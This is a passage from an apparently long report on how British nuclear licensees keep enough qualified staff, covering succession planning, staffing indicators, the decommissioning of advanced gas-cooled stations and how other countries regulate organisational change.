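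Employers recruited 8,768 people in the same year, and 7,615 of them already had experience. Many employers did not record whether their recruits came from elsewhere in the nuclear industry, so the figures do not show how many people simply moved between nuclear employers. If one licensee hires another's only reactor physics expert, the national total stays the same and the first licensee reports an experienced recruit, but the second has lost a skill that may take years to replace.

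The figures for staff movements are incomplete. Sites that appeared in both assessments grew by about 7,000 people, but recorded recruits outnumbered recorded leavers by only about 2,700. Cogent Skills has a contract to produce the assessment until 2028 and plans to improve its data on how the workforce changes.

Competition for staff is likely to increase. Employers expect to need 120,000 people by 2030, about 4,000 more each year from 2024. If 6,000 people also leave each year, employers would need to recruit about 10,000 a year, more than they managed in 2024. Much of the demand comes from work on submarines and nuclear weapons. According to Langford, defence employs over 47,000 people and expects to need around 65,000 by 2030.

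Defence is also getting most of the young recruits. Employers in the national skills plan took on over 2,000 graduates and 4,000 apprentices in its first two years. About 1,300 of the graduates and 3,100 of the apprentices went to defence, leaving roughly 700 and 900 for all the civil employers in the plan. A licensee can anticipate some of this from the Engineering Construction Industry Training Board's forecasts of demand for workers by region and sector, which World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear workforce on the rise* describes.

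The industry recruited too few young people in the past and is now short of mid-career staff, according to FE Week's *nuclear needs people power*. The skills plan aims to attract people leaving the armed forces and shrinking industries, with extra training where they need it, which should help with general engineering. But these recruits will not know the history of a particular plant, such as why someone welded a valve shut at a waste plant in 1987, and that knowledge is lost if the person who did it has retired.

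National figures cannot reveal this kind of loss. The assessment sorts workers into six broad functions, such as engineering, trades and operations. The number of nuclear engineers in Britain could rise every year even if one site lost the only engineer who understood its ventilation system.

### How a site forgets what it knew

Long-serving staff often know things they have never written down. An operator who has run a waste evaporator for thirty years may know that one of its gauges reads high in cold weather. The procedure does not mention this because the operator has always corrected for it without thinking, so even a successor with the right certificates will trust the gauge.

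People can also lose a skill without leaving their post. An engineer who once specialised in earthquake analysis may have spent the last five years managing contracts but still appear on the register as the site's earthquake specialist. Some licensees guard against this by requiring current evidence of competence, which the Safety Directors Forum says usually means work from the previous three to six months.

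A team that shrinks slowly may never attract attention. If a maintenance team of 20 loses one person a year for five years, it loses a quarter of its people, but each annual fall is only about 5% or 6%. A manager who investigates only falls of more than 10% would never investigate. Newer staff may not know that the team used to have 20 people. If repairs have been late for as long as they have worked there, they may also regard late repairs as normal.

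Because staff and knowledge can be lost gradually, licensees have good reason to compare staffing with the justified baseline instead of last year's figure. They can also keep a model structure for each type of department and compare the actual department with it. The Safety Directors Forum suggests this method for detecting "organisational drift". It works only if nobody changes the model just to match the department.

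### Preparing for departures

The usual answer is a succession plan, which names the person who will take over a job and the training they need, and which has to start early. Suppose a fuel plant has one qualified criticality assessor, who works out how to store and move nuclear material without starting a chain reaction. The plant hires a graduate who will take four years to qualify. If the assessor has the average 8% chance of leaving in any year, there is a 1 − 0.92⁴, or about 28%, chance that the assessor will leave before the graduate qualifies. For an assessor over 60, with a 20% chance of leaving each year, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

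A single named successor gives less protection than it seems to, because the graduate might leave too. At a leaving rate of 8% a year, the chance that one trainee stays for all four years is about 72%. If the plant trains two, the chance that at least one stays is about 92%. National averages are a crude guide to two or three people, so the manager should also ask the assessor when they hope to retire.

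A handover period lets the old and new post-holders work together. The newcomer can, for example, watch the operator run an evaporator through a cold spell and ask why the operator ignores a gauge. If an expert gives three months' notice and recruitment takes five, the expert will leave before the successor arrives. The company can avoid this by recruiting before anyone resigns, but it then has to pay two people for what the budget may show as one job, and the second person looks like an obvious saving when money is short.

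Some sites try to record what staff know before they leave. The Safety Directors Forum describes schemes for the "Retention of Critical Knowledge", which can include recorded interviews with departing staff. Such schemes are worth running, especially to record the history of old plant. But short notice periods may leave too little time for them, and an interviewer who has never worked on the evaporator may not think to ask whether the weather affects it. Staff who read the transcripts also still need practice.

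Retired experts sometimes return part-time, which can give a company time to train replacements. Renewing their contracts without training anyone only postpones the loss of expertise. The Forum counts dependence on post-retirement contracts as a vulnerability because a retired person can stop working at any time.

Licensees can also put a long vacancy or absence through the change procedure, but temporary cover can make its effects hard to see. If the maintenance manager falls ill, for example, the deputy may step up, a senior engineer may cover for the deputy, and a junior engineer may cover for the senior one. Three people are then doing jobs they have not done before, but the only visible gap is one junior engineer, which hardly seems worth a risk assessment. The Forum's list of possible indicators sensibly includes the number of staff on temporary promotion and the number with less than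 a year or two in their role.

When licensees review the combined effect of small changes, they also need to include departures that never went through the change procedure. If a department made two approved cuts and also lost three people it never replaced, its register of changes will list only the two cuts.

### What to measure

Leading indicators give early warning, while lagging ones, such as accidents and injuries, record harm that has already happened. Resignations and missed training, like overtime, are hard to classify. The Safety Directors Forum lists them as lagging, which is reasonable if the aim is to detect a loss of expertise, since a resignation is itself such a loss. If the aim is to prevent an accident, a resignation can still give useful warning.

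ONR wants a licensee's indicators to cover whether it has enough people, whether those people have the right skills, and whether the safety work is getting done. Each of the common indicators has a weakness:

| Indicator | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies | Work that nobody has been hired to do | The figure improves if the company deletes the post |
| Overtime | A team too small for its work | Staff may not record all their hours |
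| Maintenance backlog | Repairs arriving faster than staff can do them | Managers can extend the deadlines |
| Training completed | Whether staff are gaining and renewing qualifications | Attending a course does not prove ability |
| Single-person dependencies | Skills that one resignation would remove | The named deputy may never have done the work |
| Time to competence | How early to start training a successor | It falls if assessors lower the standard |

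The percentage of posts filled is popular because it is easy to calculate and to explain to a board. This invented site has filled 95% of its 200 baseline posts:

| Skill | Posts | Filled | Qualified to work unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant operation | 90 | 87 | 84 |
| Maintenance | 60 | 56 | 52 |
| Engineering and safety cases | 34 | 32 | 28 |
| Radiation protection | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Criticality assessment | 2 | 2 | 0 |
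| Total | 200 | 190 | 176 |

Only the criticality team cannot do its job, although it is also the only team with every post filled. Its two experienced assessors left within a year of each other, and the company replaced both with graduates who were not yet qualified. The personnel system recorded two vacancies and then two successful appointments. The exemption for replacing one qualified person with another should not have applied, but the system would not detect this because it records only whether a post is occupied.

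Counting qualified people instead gives 176 out of 200, or 88%. That figure is better, but it still looks like a mild shortage spread across the site. The board would learn more from a short list of the essential skills for which the site has only one qualified person or none. The list would have included criticality assessment as soon as the first assessor left, while the second was still there to train a successor.

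The site could hire a consultant for urgent assessments, but it would have no employee able to judge the consultant's work. It might have to postpone any movement of nuclear material that needed a new assessment. The delay would probably be safe but expensive, and managers could not have foreseen it from the 95% figure.

### Do the indicators predict accidents?

There is little evidence that staffing indicators predict serious accidents, but there is better evidence against relying on injury rates. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had treated its falling personal injury rate as a sign that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. Most injuries at work come from things like falls and strains, whose causes have little to do with the condition of a refinery's pipes and vessels, so a company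 can reduce its injury rate while its most dangerous equipment deteriorates.

In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power station in Ohio, discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's performance indicators for the plant had been green. They covered matters such as unplanned shutdowns and the availability of safety systems, and none of them measured corrosion of the lid. Davis-Besse and Texas City are both reasons to distrust green indicators, although neither was a test of staffing indicators.

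The 1999 audit of British Energy offers some support for leading indicators, since the auditors found high overtime and singleton experts in teams they judged too small. An indicator can be a fair measure of understaffing or overwork even if nobody can say how much either adds to the risk of a meltdown.

Serious accidents are too rare to show whether staffing indicators predict them. If half of Britain's 36 licensed sites had good indicators and a one-in-a-thousand chance each of a serious accident per year, and the other half had bad indicators and twice the risk, there would be an accident about every 19 years. Researchers would need roughly 70 accidents to be reasonably sure of detecting the difference, which would take about 1,300 years.

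A licensee can test its indicators against problems that are more frequent than large accidents, such as failed equipment tests or mistakes that a second engineer catches. If overtime in a department regularly rises a few months before its error rate does, the overtime figure is worth watching. But small errors may have different causes from large accidents, so a licensee that relied only on this test could repeat BP's mistake. Counts of reported errors also depend on how willing staff are to report them, so staff who trust their managers may report more errors than staff at a worse site who keep quiet.

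The other objection is that people manipulate the figures they are judged by. If managers' bonuses depend on filling 95% of posts, they have a reason to appoint trainees quickly, delete posts that are hard to fill, and leave the slow search for a criticality assessor until last. They can do all of this without lying, and the site in the table could have reached 95% this way.

Both objections are serious if a company uses the indicators as scores, but matter much less if it uses them to decide where to investigate. A 30% rise in a team's overtime might result from a planned maintenance shutdown, one person's illness or a permanent shortage of staff, and a manager can usually find out which by talking to the team. That conversation is justified even without 1,300 years of accident data. In its 2026 guide, ONR similarly wants licensees to combine performance figures with audits, reviews and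 operating experience, especially at senior levels.

Surveys and confidential reports can help because staff may mention an impossible workload before it appears in the backlog. In October 2026 the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which owns Sellafield, used *The NDA group People Report* (2026) to bring together employee surveys, workforce data and information on how staff raise concerns. It did so after the Public Accounts Committee recommended publishing information on the group's organisational health, and it intends to use the results as a baseline for measuring progress. However, a survey of a whole workforce is poorly suited to finding a missing specialist, since the two criticality trainees might say they are happy at work.

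Managers can also easily ignore an indicator that only prompts questions. A busy manager can ask about overtime every quarter, get a plausible answer each time and do nothing. A few figures should therefore trigger fixed actions. If nobody on the site is qualified in an essential skill, the work that depends on it should stop until somebody is. If only one person is qualified, a director should have to approve the plan for training another.

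The best way to check whether a site depends on a single expert may be to do without that person for a while. For example, a deputy could carry out the next real criticality assessment alone, with the expert reviewing it only at the end. If the deputy cannot finish it, the licensee has found the gap while the expert is still available to fill it.

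## How is capability kept when a power station stops generating?

Staff who know that a power station is closing may leave before the licensee can spare them. The closing date can also move by years at short notice, and dismantling the station takes skills that nobody there needed much while it was generating. These problems complicate what should otherwise be one of the easier organisational changes to plan, since the licensee knows years in advance that it will need fewer people.

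Britain's seven advanced gas-cooled stations are at different points in this process. When EDF bought them in 2009, all seven were due to close by 2023, but four are still running. In July 2026 EDF gave Heysham 1 and Hartlepool two more years, according to World Nuclear News' *EDF extends life of UK's Heysham 1 and Hartlepool* (2026), so all four are now due to close in the same month. After a station closes, EDF removes the fuel. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority (NDA) then takes over the site, and its subsidiary, Nuclear Restoration Services (NRS), becomes the licensee and dismantles the station.

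| Station | Closure | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dungeness B | 2021 | EDF is removing the fuel |
| Hunterston B | January 2022 | Free of fuel; NRS has held the licence since 1 April 2026 |
| Hinkley Point B | August 2022 | Free of fuel; NRS has held the licence since 1 October 2026 |
| Heysham 1, Hartlepool | Due March 2030 | Generating |
| Heysham 2, Torness | Due March 2030 | Generating |

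NRS expects to take over the other five sites during the next decade, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear power site transfer programme wins national award* (2026).

### A different organisation at each stage

| Stage | Main hazards | Work that grows |
|---|---|---|
| Last years of generation | Everything in the operating safety case | Inspecting old plant; preparing for closure |
| Defuelling | Fuel that still needs cooling; dropped fuel; fire | Handling fuel and sending it away |
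| Dismantling | Radioactive waste and contaminated plant; lifting, electricity, falls and fire | Demolition, sorting waste, supervising contractors |
| Care and maintenance | The radioactive reactor structure; corrosion and weather | Periodic inspection; looking after records |

The nuclear baseline has to follow these changes. Under principle DC.7 of its safety assessment principles, ONR expects the safety case to show that the licensee has a suitable organisation and enough people to finish decommissioning safely, and it expects the licensee to keep demonstrating this through a staffing baseline. A licensee that only deleted posts from its operating baseline would end up with a small team of reactor operators and no one to plan the demolition work.

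At Hunterston B, about 400 people worked on defuelling and 246 of them got jobs in the decommissioning organisation. EDF's *UK Nuclear Fleet Stakeholder Update* (2026) adds that more than 100 of the 246 had retrained for new roles. The station therefore lost almost two-fifths of its posts, and at least two-fifths of the people who stayed changed jobs. A headcount would show only the lost posts, but the job changes may be the greater risk, because an experienced fuel handler can be a novice at supervising a demolition contractor.

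### Before the closing date

Engineers who expect to be made redundant in three years have good reason to take another job now. Those who can find one most easily are often the hardest to replace, and few people will apply for a post that will soon end. The licensee needs most of its engineers after closure as well as before, because the fuel still has to be removed.

A life extension causes the opposite problem. Until September 2025, Heysham 1 and Hartlepool were due to close in March 2027. EDF then moved the date to March 2028, and ten months later to March 2030. The first decision came 18 months before the closing date it replaced, and the second came 20 months before. If a control room operator takes two years to train, a station that had stopped replacing its operators would have been short of them during the extension. World Nuclear News reports that EDF's review in 2026 covered workforce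 planning as well as the boilers and graphite cores, which is sensible because a shortage of staff can also rule out an extension.

The closure dates may change again. The leader of the local council thinks Torness could run until 2032 or even 2034, according to nuclear-news' *Torness could keep generating power for years beyond 2030* (2026), but EDF has not decided this. The condition of the graphite will probably determine when each station closes, and a bad inspection result could bring a closure forward. EDF has prepared for early closure by getting the safety cases for defuelling approved at all four stations. It is harder to plan staffing for both an early closure and an extension. The safer course is to keep recruiting for an extension until the board has ruled one out, and to accept that some of the recruits may be surplus.

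To keep people, a licensee can offer a retention payment, a bonus for staying until an agreed point. A calendar date is a poor choice because closure may be postponed. If a station promised its operators a bonus for staying until a planned closure in March 2027, a three-year extension would leave it paying the bonus well before the reactors shut and then having to offer another. Tying the bonus to an event, such as the removal of the last fuel, avoids this, but the same extension would make staff wait three more years for the money, and somebody close to retirement might leave sooner. The licensee could pay part of the bonus every year and the rest at the end. It could also save money by offering the bonus only for posts that its vulnerability analysis identifies as hard to fill.

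The promise of another job may do more than a bonus to retain staff. EDF has moved people from closed stations to its generating stations, central support teams and new projects. In 2025, 91 people moved from the existing stations to Hinkley Point C. This keeps their skills in the industry, but Hinkley Point C has a different licensee, so the licensee that runs the existing stations lost them.

Redeployment will become harder in 2030. When Hunterston B closed, several similar stations were still generating and could use its staff. If the last four close together, Sizewell B will be the only one of EDF's existing stations still generating, and all four will need their fuel handlers at the same time. Hunterston B sent away almost 350 flasks of fuel, according to Nuclear Engineering International. If each of the four sends about as many, the total will be about 1,400. EDF wants to be able to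 send nine flasks a week. At that rate the work would take about three years, and no station could spare its experts for another during that time.

### While the fuel is still there

Shutting a reactor down stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat and must stay cool. Defuelling uses much the same equipment and skills as the refuelling the station has always done, but at a faster rate. It took two years and ten months at Hunterston B and has gone more slowly at Dungeness B, which has an unusual design. By January 2026, more than four years after Dungeness B closed, its first reactor was only about a quarter empty. The site still has a large workforce, which EDF lists as about 550 employees and over 200 full-time contractors.

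Hunterston B made its first large staff cut when one of its two reactors was empty of fuel. The plan, which ONR inspected in 2023, removed 24 posts from the operations department, including 11 shift operations engineers and ten technicians. EDF had listed the tasks that would no longer be needed once the first reactor's fuel was gone, and the hours each had taken. It also planned a period of shadow working to test the smaller team, and kept some surplus staff for resilience. ONR thought this adequate.

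ONR was not satisfied with the case for removing one of the two reactor desk engineers from the emergency team. EDF had shown that an emergency was less likely and that the crew would have longer to respond, but not that the engineers would have less to do. The objection was a good one, because an accident may still need two people even if it has become ten times rarer. Only a task-by-task analysis, like those used to set minimum staffing levels, can show whether one would be enough. ONR raised a minor issue and gave a green rating overall.

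ONR also placed a hold point on the cuts. EDF could not make them until ONR had accepted both the reduction in workload and a new emergency plan, and had confirmed in writing that it had no objection. ONR advised the station to keep enough people for the old plan in case approval of the new one was late. LC 36 does not itself require a licensee to wait for ONR in this way before starting a change.

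An exercise at Dungeness B in April 2026 shows the kind of emergency a closed station may still have to handle, and suggests that having enough trained people does not guarantee an adequate response. The scenario, set out of hours, involved a dropped fuel assembly, a release of contamination and carbon dioxide, and a fire in the turbine hall, with three casualties and one person missing. The station deployed its teams promptly and accounted for everybody in time. But ONR found shortfalls in first aid, contamination control, decisions at the scene and the capacity to manage several casualties at once. It judged the performance inadequate and rated it amber. Only five months earlier, ONR had rated the station's emergency arrangements green, partly because it had enough trained people to fill the emergency roles.

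### After the last fuel has gone

Removing the fuel reduces the danger more than any other step. According to ONR's *Hunterston B Power Station Post Defuelling Safety Case* (2025), no credible accident at the site could now give a member of the public more than 1 millisievert of radiation or a worker more than 20, which are the same as the ordinary legal limits for a year. The reactors need no cooling, and no accident requires anyone to restore electricity within a set time. The worst fault involving lifting equipment might give a worker 11 millisieverts.

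This allowed EDF to replace the old emergency organisation with a core team whose size varies between working hours and nights. The new safety case covers a quiet site where people maintain buildings and process waste, but not the demolition of contaminated plant, which will need further justification. Risks to workers may therefore rise again as dismantling begins. ONR also found weaknesses in how EDF's new assessment standard dealt with fires and combinations of hazards.

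Ordinary industrial hazards remain after the fuel is removed. EDF left electrical systems out of Hunterston B's schedule of nuclear safety maintenance because a power failure could no longer cause a nuclear accident. In November 2025, five weeks after the decommissioning organisation took over, the site had an electrical safety incident. ONR found significant breaches of the electricity regulations and served an improvement notice about a 415-volt cable, which it closed in 2026 after EDF had made the required improvements. There is no evidence that the reorganisation caused the incident. However, the incident suggests that the nuclear baseline is limited at this stage, because it can stop including competent electricians when a cable is more likely than the reactor to kill someone.

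ONR inspected the new organisation on 17 December 2025. ONR (2026) reported good control of work in the construction office, but found weaknesses in how EDF was running the new organisation and making sure its staff were competent. EDF had made the change in a sensible order, after the fuel had gone and with the new safety case in place, but still had these problems less than four months before it was due to hand over the site.

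### Handing the site to another company

NRS could not inherit EDF's licence and had to apply for its own, which it did a year before the transfer. ONR announced the application in *Regulator receives application for dutyholder change at Hunterston B* (2025). Most of the staff stayed on after the transfer, but they now had to meet NRS's standards of competence, and the site could no longer rely on EDF's central engineers. EDF had reduced the disruption by basing the new safety case on an NRS standard, and staff had rehearsed the arrangements that would change.

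ONR (2026) describes what followed the critical December inspection. In February, inspectors judged that EDF was adequately managing the risks from gaps in competence until the transfer. In February and March, they looked at NRS, the company taking over the site. EDF and NRS had agreed a prioritised development plan for everybody on the site, and NRS had assessed its vulnerabilities and introduced controls so that only competent people would do safety-related work. ONR signed the new licence on 18 March. In June, it inspected the organisation again, including its supervision of contractors, and found it capable of the current work.

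ONR licensed NRS while some of the staff still had training to complete. That seems reasonable on a site without fuel, where a job can usually wait for a qualified person, but it would be much harder to defend at a generating station. ONR's published account does not list the missing skills, so outsiders cannot tell how serious the gaps were.

Hinkley Point B followed six months later. ONR had already rated it green for LC 36 in November 2025, finding the proposals for the dismantling organisation adequate and noting that the station was working to improve its training compliance. However, ONR was judging a plan, and Hunterston B's shortfalls appeared only once its new structure was in use.

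Before Hinkley Point B transferred from EDF to NRS, ONR paused its usual inspections of compliance with EDF's arrangements and checked whether the site was ready for NRS's arrangements (ONR, 2026). ONR assigned the checks to the officer who had led the transition at Hunterston B. Focusing on the new arrangements carried some risk because EDF's arrangements remained in force until October, but inspectors continued to visit often. About 250 workers moved to NRS (nuclear-news, *New chapter begins in Hinkley Point B decommissioning*, 2026).

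### Magnox, Dounreay and care and maintenance

NRS has done this kind of work for years, previously as Magnox Ltd, the licensee for the Magnox stations, whose reactors preceded Britain's advanced gas-cooled ones. In April 2023 Magnox Ltd absorbed the company that held the licence for Dounreay, the site whose dependence on contractors the regulators had criticised in 1998, and it was later renamed Nuclear Restoration Services. It now holds the licences for fifteen sites, including Hunterston B and Hinkley Point B.

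A company with many sites can move a waste specialist from a site where the work is finished to one where it is not, which a single-site licensee cannot do. Some issues at Dounreay remained unresolved after the merger. Three years later, ONR (2026) was inspecting compliance with LC 36 and corporate governance there, and reviewing improvements meant to return the site to routine regulatory attention.

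Most of the other sites need far less. Bradwell, in Essex, became the first Magnox station to enter care and maintenance in 2018. In this stage, the licensee has cleared or sealed most of the site and leaves the reactor structure alone for decades, with few or no staff based there. Much of the radiation from old reactor steel comes from cobalt-60, which loses half its radioactivity every 5.3 years. After 70 years, roughly a ten-thousandth remains, so people can dismantle the reactor much more safely.

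Knowledge of the site is also lost over time. In 2039, Hinkley Point B is due to enter a quiet period of up to 70 years, so dismantling of its reactors may not start until around 2109. The people doing that work will not be able to ask anybody who worked at the station. Capability in this stage depends on good records and on the licensee still employing people who can understand them.

ONR used to approve every amendment to the emergency plans for such sites, however small. Each approval took one or more specialists, an inspector, a senior reviewer and a director's signature. ONR's *PR-01653 Withdrawal of formal permissioning of Site Emergency Plans* (2025) explains why ONR ended this practice at eleven NRS sites and several belonging to other companies.

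These sites have no significant potential for an accidental chain reaction and hardly any used fuel that could contaminate the surrounding area. The remaining hazard is mainly to workers. The sites fall into the same international emergency category as some hospitals. ONR left Dounreay out because its hazards are different, so the lighter treatment depends on the site rather than on who holds the licence.

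The licensees must still have adequate emergency arrangements. ONR continues to visit, typically once a quarter, and to watch exercises. It can bring back formal approval if needed.

That decision concerned LC 11, but ONR applies similar reasoning to LC 36. It accepts a simplified change procedure at lower-hazard sites, typically those below the threshold in the 2019 regulations on radiation emergencies. At a site with 60 staff, a manager's short assessment and an independent check might replace the committees and long reports that a generating station would need. A badly planned staff cut there is unlikely to harm the public, and staff can use the time saved to remove waste.

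ONR still expects a proportionate risk assessment of each organisational change, and considers this particularly important when a licensee plans to cut staff before entering care and maintenance. If those 60 people are to become five, the licensee must first establish who will answer an alarm, who will inspect the roof after a storm and who knows what is behind each sealed door. Staff at a generating station may notice a mistake in this planning within weeks, as repairs fall behind, but on a site where almost nobody works it could go unnoticed for years, until after the people who could have corrected it have gone.

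## How do other countries regulate organisational change?

Most countries with nuclear power stations accept that a badly planned reorganisation can weaken safety, but they disagree about whether the regulator should examine reorganisations beforehand. The Convention on Nuclear Safety, the treaty under which Britain described its arrangements in 1998, obliges governments to ensure that each installation has adequate money and enough qualified staff, but it contains nothing specific about reorganisations. More detailed rules come from international standards and national law.

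### Requirements and advice

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) publishes safety requirements, which set out what operators "shall" do, and guides, which set out what they "should" do. Even the requirements normally bind an operator only if its government or regulator adopts them.

Under SSR-2/2, the requirements for running power stations, an operator must analyse in advance any proposed organisational change that might be important to safety. It must also manage changes to its structure within the same formal programme as modifications to plant. Britain's comparison between the two therefore also appears in the international requirements. SSR-2/2 is weaker on permission because, as the IAEA explains in a 2022 guide, operators must submit proposals for approval "where so required by the State's regulations". A country that never asks for approval can still meet the standard.

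GSR Part 2, the IAEA's requirements on leadership and management, is more general. The passage ONR quotes requires a management system to identify changes with significant implications for safety and ensure that they are "appropriately analysed".

The rest of the 2022 guide is advice, much of which matches the British procedure. It adds that an operator should avoid restructuring so often that the organisation becomes unstable, and should have a related group, or peers from another plant, review each step of a large change. Peers from another plant are a useful addition to the British procedure because they have no stake in the promised savings, though they may not know which of the site's engineers everybody else depends on.

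The IAEA has been revising SSR-2/2. A draft, *Safety of Nuclear Power Plants*, which it sent to member states for comment, would require a risk assessment before any organisational change. It would also require operators to describe all roles "important" for safe operation, not only the "critical" ones covered by the present text. Operators would submit proposals for approval "in accordance with regulatory requirements". That sounds firmer than the present wording, but a country whose regulations don't require approval could probably still comply.

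*Managing Change in the Nuclear Industry* (2003), also known as INSAG-18, is a 12-page report by the IAEA's International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group for company directors, senior executives and senior regulators. The group recommended managing organisational changes in a similar way to engineering changes, and identified what regulators should review when a licensee proposes an organisational change. The report has no legal force. The group chose its readers well, because a board can commit a company to a cut long before any manager fills in a change form, as Sellafield's board did in 2021.

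### Common rules in western Europe

The Western European Nuclear Regulators' Association (WENRA) has come closest to turning this advice into a common rule. Its members agree on "reference levels", which are practices they expect in all their countries. Under WENRA's *Safety Reference Levels for Existing Reactors 2020* (2021), an operator must justify and document its structure, including for emergencies. Before making any change that might be significant for safety, it must justify the change and plan it carefully, and it must evaluate the change afterwards. The rule dates from at least 2007, when WENRA used the same words (WENRA, 2007).

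WENRA applies the same test separately to changes in staff numbers. This closes a loophole, because a company can remove a quarter of a department without changing the lines of authority on its organisation chart. Operators must also have a long-term staffing plan. WENRA takes this to mean detailed planning for three to five years and predictions of changes such as retirements for at least ten years.

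Two of the reference levels require the operator always to have enough competent staff of its own to understand the plant's design, operation and safety case, and to specify, manage and evaluate contractors' safety work. These requirements match what ONR calls core safety capability and the intelligent customer. A 2016 French decree limits how many tiers of subcontractors may carry out important work at a nuclear installation, while ONR only advises against unnecessarily long supply chains.

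WENRA's reference levels on structure and staffing do not require operators to get the regulator's permission to reorganise. WENRA has harmonised what operators must do but has left each country to decide how far its regulator should intervene.

### Advice for regulators

The most detailed international advice on that decision is *Managing and Regulating Organisational Change in Nuclear Installations* (2004), from the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, through which industrial countries share nuclear research and experience. The paper's method has the same main parts as the British one, which is unsurprising, since its main author, Craig Reiersen, worked for the NII. Specialists from Belgium, Spain and the American regulator also contributed, and the agency presented the result as a consensus.

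They agreed on the method but not on how closely a regulator should supervise it. The agency listed several reasons why practice might reasonably differ:

- The law may give a regulator little power to inspect how a company manages itself.
- Some countries license by permission, and others by detailed rules.
- Regulators may weigh the safety concerns against the benefits differently.
- A regulator may not have enough staff who are qualified to judge an organisation.

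An inspector who has spent twenty years inspecting pressure vessels may be no better than the licensee's managers at predicting whether two departments will work well together.

The agency advised regulators not to examine every proposal, because this would waste effort and delay changes that might improve safety. It also warned them not to take over responsibility for the change, even by implication. If a regulator tells a licensee which of two structures to choose and that structure fails, the licensee can blame the regulator. The agency recommended that regulators define what a good change procedure contains and let the licensee decide on the organisation.

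Regulators can also do harm by being slow, because a late decision prolongs staff's uncertainty about their jobs. The agency therefore suggested that licensees tell the regulator early when to expect a proposal, so that people are ready to assess it.

A strike by operators may leave a plant as short of people as a reorganisation could, but it is not a proposed change. The agency expected licensees to have separate arrangements for keeping the plant safe during such events, and to use the change procedure only if the event led to a decision to reorganise.

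The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *CSNI Technical Opinion Papers No. 14* (2011) returned to how licensees are structured and staffed. It said that well-trained, well-resourced and well-led organisations perform better in a crisis, and that growing use of contractors was creating new challenges.

### The same cut in four countries

The power station in the earlier example wanted to cut its engineering department from 24 posts to 18. In Britain, this Category 2 change would need a written justification and advance notice to ONR, which could require its agreement before the change went ahead.

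American law contains no general duty to justify a reorganisation. It has a set of narrower rules instead, which predate the revision of nuclear regulations that President Trump ordered in 2025. Besides the rules on shift staffing, the main ones are:

- **Ownership.** A company needs the NRC's written consent to transfer a reactor licence, or control of one, to somebody else. The NRC considers whether the new holder has the money and technical ability to run the plant.
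- **Emergencies and security.** A company can change its emergency plan without approval only if its analysis shows that the plan will remain as effective. A similar rule protects security plans.
- **Quality assurance.** A company needs approval for a change that reduces its commitments on quality assurance. The rule exempts reorganisations that leave quality staff with enough authority and independence from cost and schedule.

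The quality assurance rule is the closest to LC 36, but it protects the people who check the work, not the engineers who do it.

The NRC once had more control over companies' organisational structure. A reactor's technical specifications, which form part of its licence, include provisions on organisation and management. They used to contain organisation charts as well, so changing a chart could require a licence amendment. In 1988 the NRC invited companies to remove the charts because it had found that they did little to help its reviewers. That was probably sensible, since a chart shows who reports to whom but not whether anybody has time to do the work.

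An American station would need to check how the cut would affect its emergency plan. The cut would leave the emergency rota one person short. If the company trained one more engineer for the rota, it could probably remove all six posts without asking the NRC. The NRC's resident inspectors would no doubt hear about the cut, and the NRC could intervene by order if it had grounds. But the company would not have to show beforehand that 18 engineers were enough.

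Canada relies on the operator's management system. Power reactor licences require one that meets a national standard, whose principles include controlling changes. Operators must also notify CNSC in writing of changes to the policies, programmes and methods on which it based the licence. When the people responsible for managing the licensed activity change, operators have 15 days to report it. The cut to the engineering department might therefore require notification but not permission, unless it took the station outside the basis of its licence. CNSC inspectors can order a licensee to take measures they consider necessary for safety.

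Sweden's general nuclear safety regulations of 2008 were closer to the British approach. They treated technical and organisational changes together. If a change of either kind could affect the conditions described in a plant's safety report, the operator had to review the change twice, the second time through an independent safety department. The operator then had to notify the regulator before making the change, and the regulator could impose further conditions. Newer regulations for power reactors took effect in 2022.

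| Country | Before the cut from 24 posts to 18 | What the regulator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Written justification and advance notice | Require its agreement first; direct a halt once the change is under way |
| United States | Check against the emergency plan and other specific commitments | Refuse a less effective emergency plan; issue an order if it has grounds |
| Canada | Control through the management system; written notice if licensed programmes change | Refuse a change outside the basis of the licence; order safety measures |
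| Sweden (2008 rules) | Two internal reviews and advance notice, if the cut could affect the safety report | Impose conditions before the change |

A company could escape the Swedish test by describing its organisation so vaguely in the safety report that no cut would conflict with the description. Britain's ONR gives companies no such incentive, because it assumes that every change may affect safety until the licensee shows otherwise.

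### Should a regulator judge the organisation at all?

The case for leaving reorganisations to managers is that a regulator's job is to protect the public from accidents, and it can do this by checking the plant. If the pumps work, the repairs are on time and the operators pass their tests, the number of engineers the company employs should not matter. Managers also know more about their staff than an inspector does, and they bear the consequences of a reorganisation.

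American regulators sympathised with parts of this argument when electricity markets opened to competition. In the late 1990s, according to Nuclear Engineering International, NRC commissioner Nils Diaz said the NRC should protect the public without unnecessarily impeding companies' efforts to compete. Many companies went further and argued that the most profitable stations were also the safest, so safety and efficiency did not conflict.

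Even if the profitable stations were the safest, that would not show that cutting staff is safe. A well-run station may need fewer people because its equipment seldom breaks down. If a badly run station cut its staff to the same level, it would still have its breakdowns but fewer people to repair them. Shirley Jackson, a former head of the NRC, agreed that the best plants did well on both counts, but said that the issue was "not whether licensees are lean and mean, but how they get there". She wanted any company planning to become lean to have an integrated plan that put safety first.

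Jackson's condition is close to the British position, but LC 36 requires the licensee to write the plan down before it cuts anything. An American company could satisfy every specific rule without producing a written plan. In 2014 the NRC's inspection manual included "change management" among the aspects of human performance that inspectors consider, but inspectors use these aspects to explain a problem they have already found.

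The British reply is that performance falls only after capability has been lost. This reasoning lay behind the NII's audit of British Energy. Suppose a station loses both of its metallurgists in 2027, and their predictions of which welds will crack stay reliable for another four years. A regulator that watched only the plant would see nothing wrong until 2031. If replacements then took five years to recruit and train, the station would have no reliable predictions until 2036, even if the regulator acted immediately.

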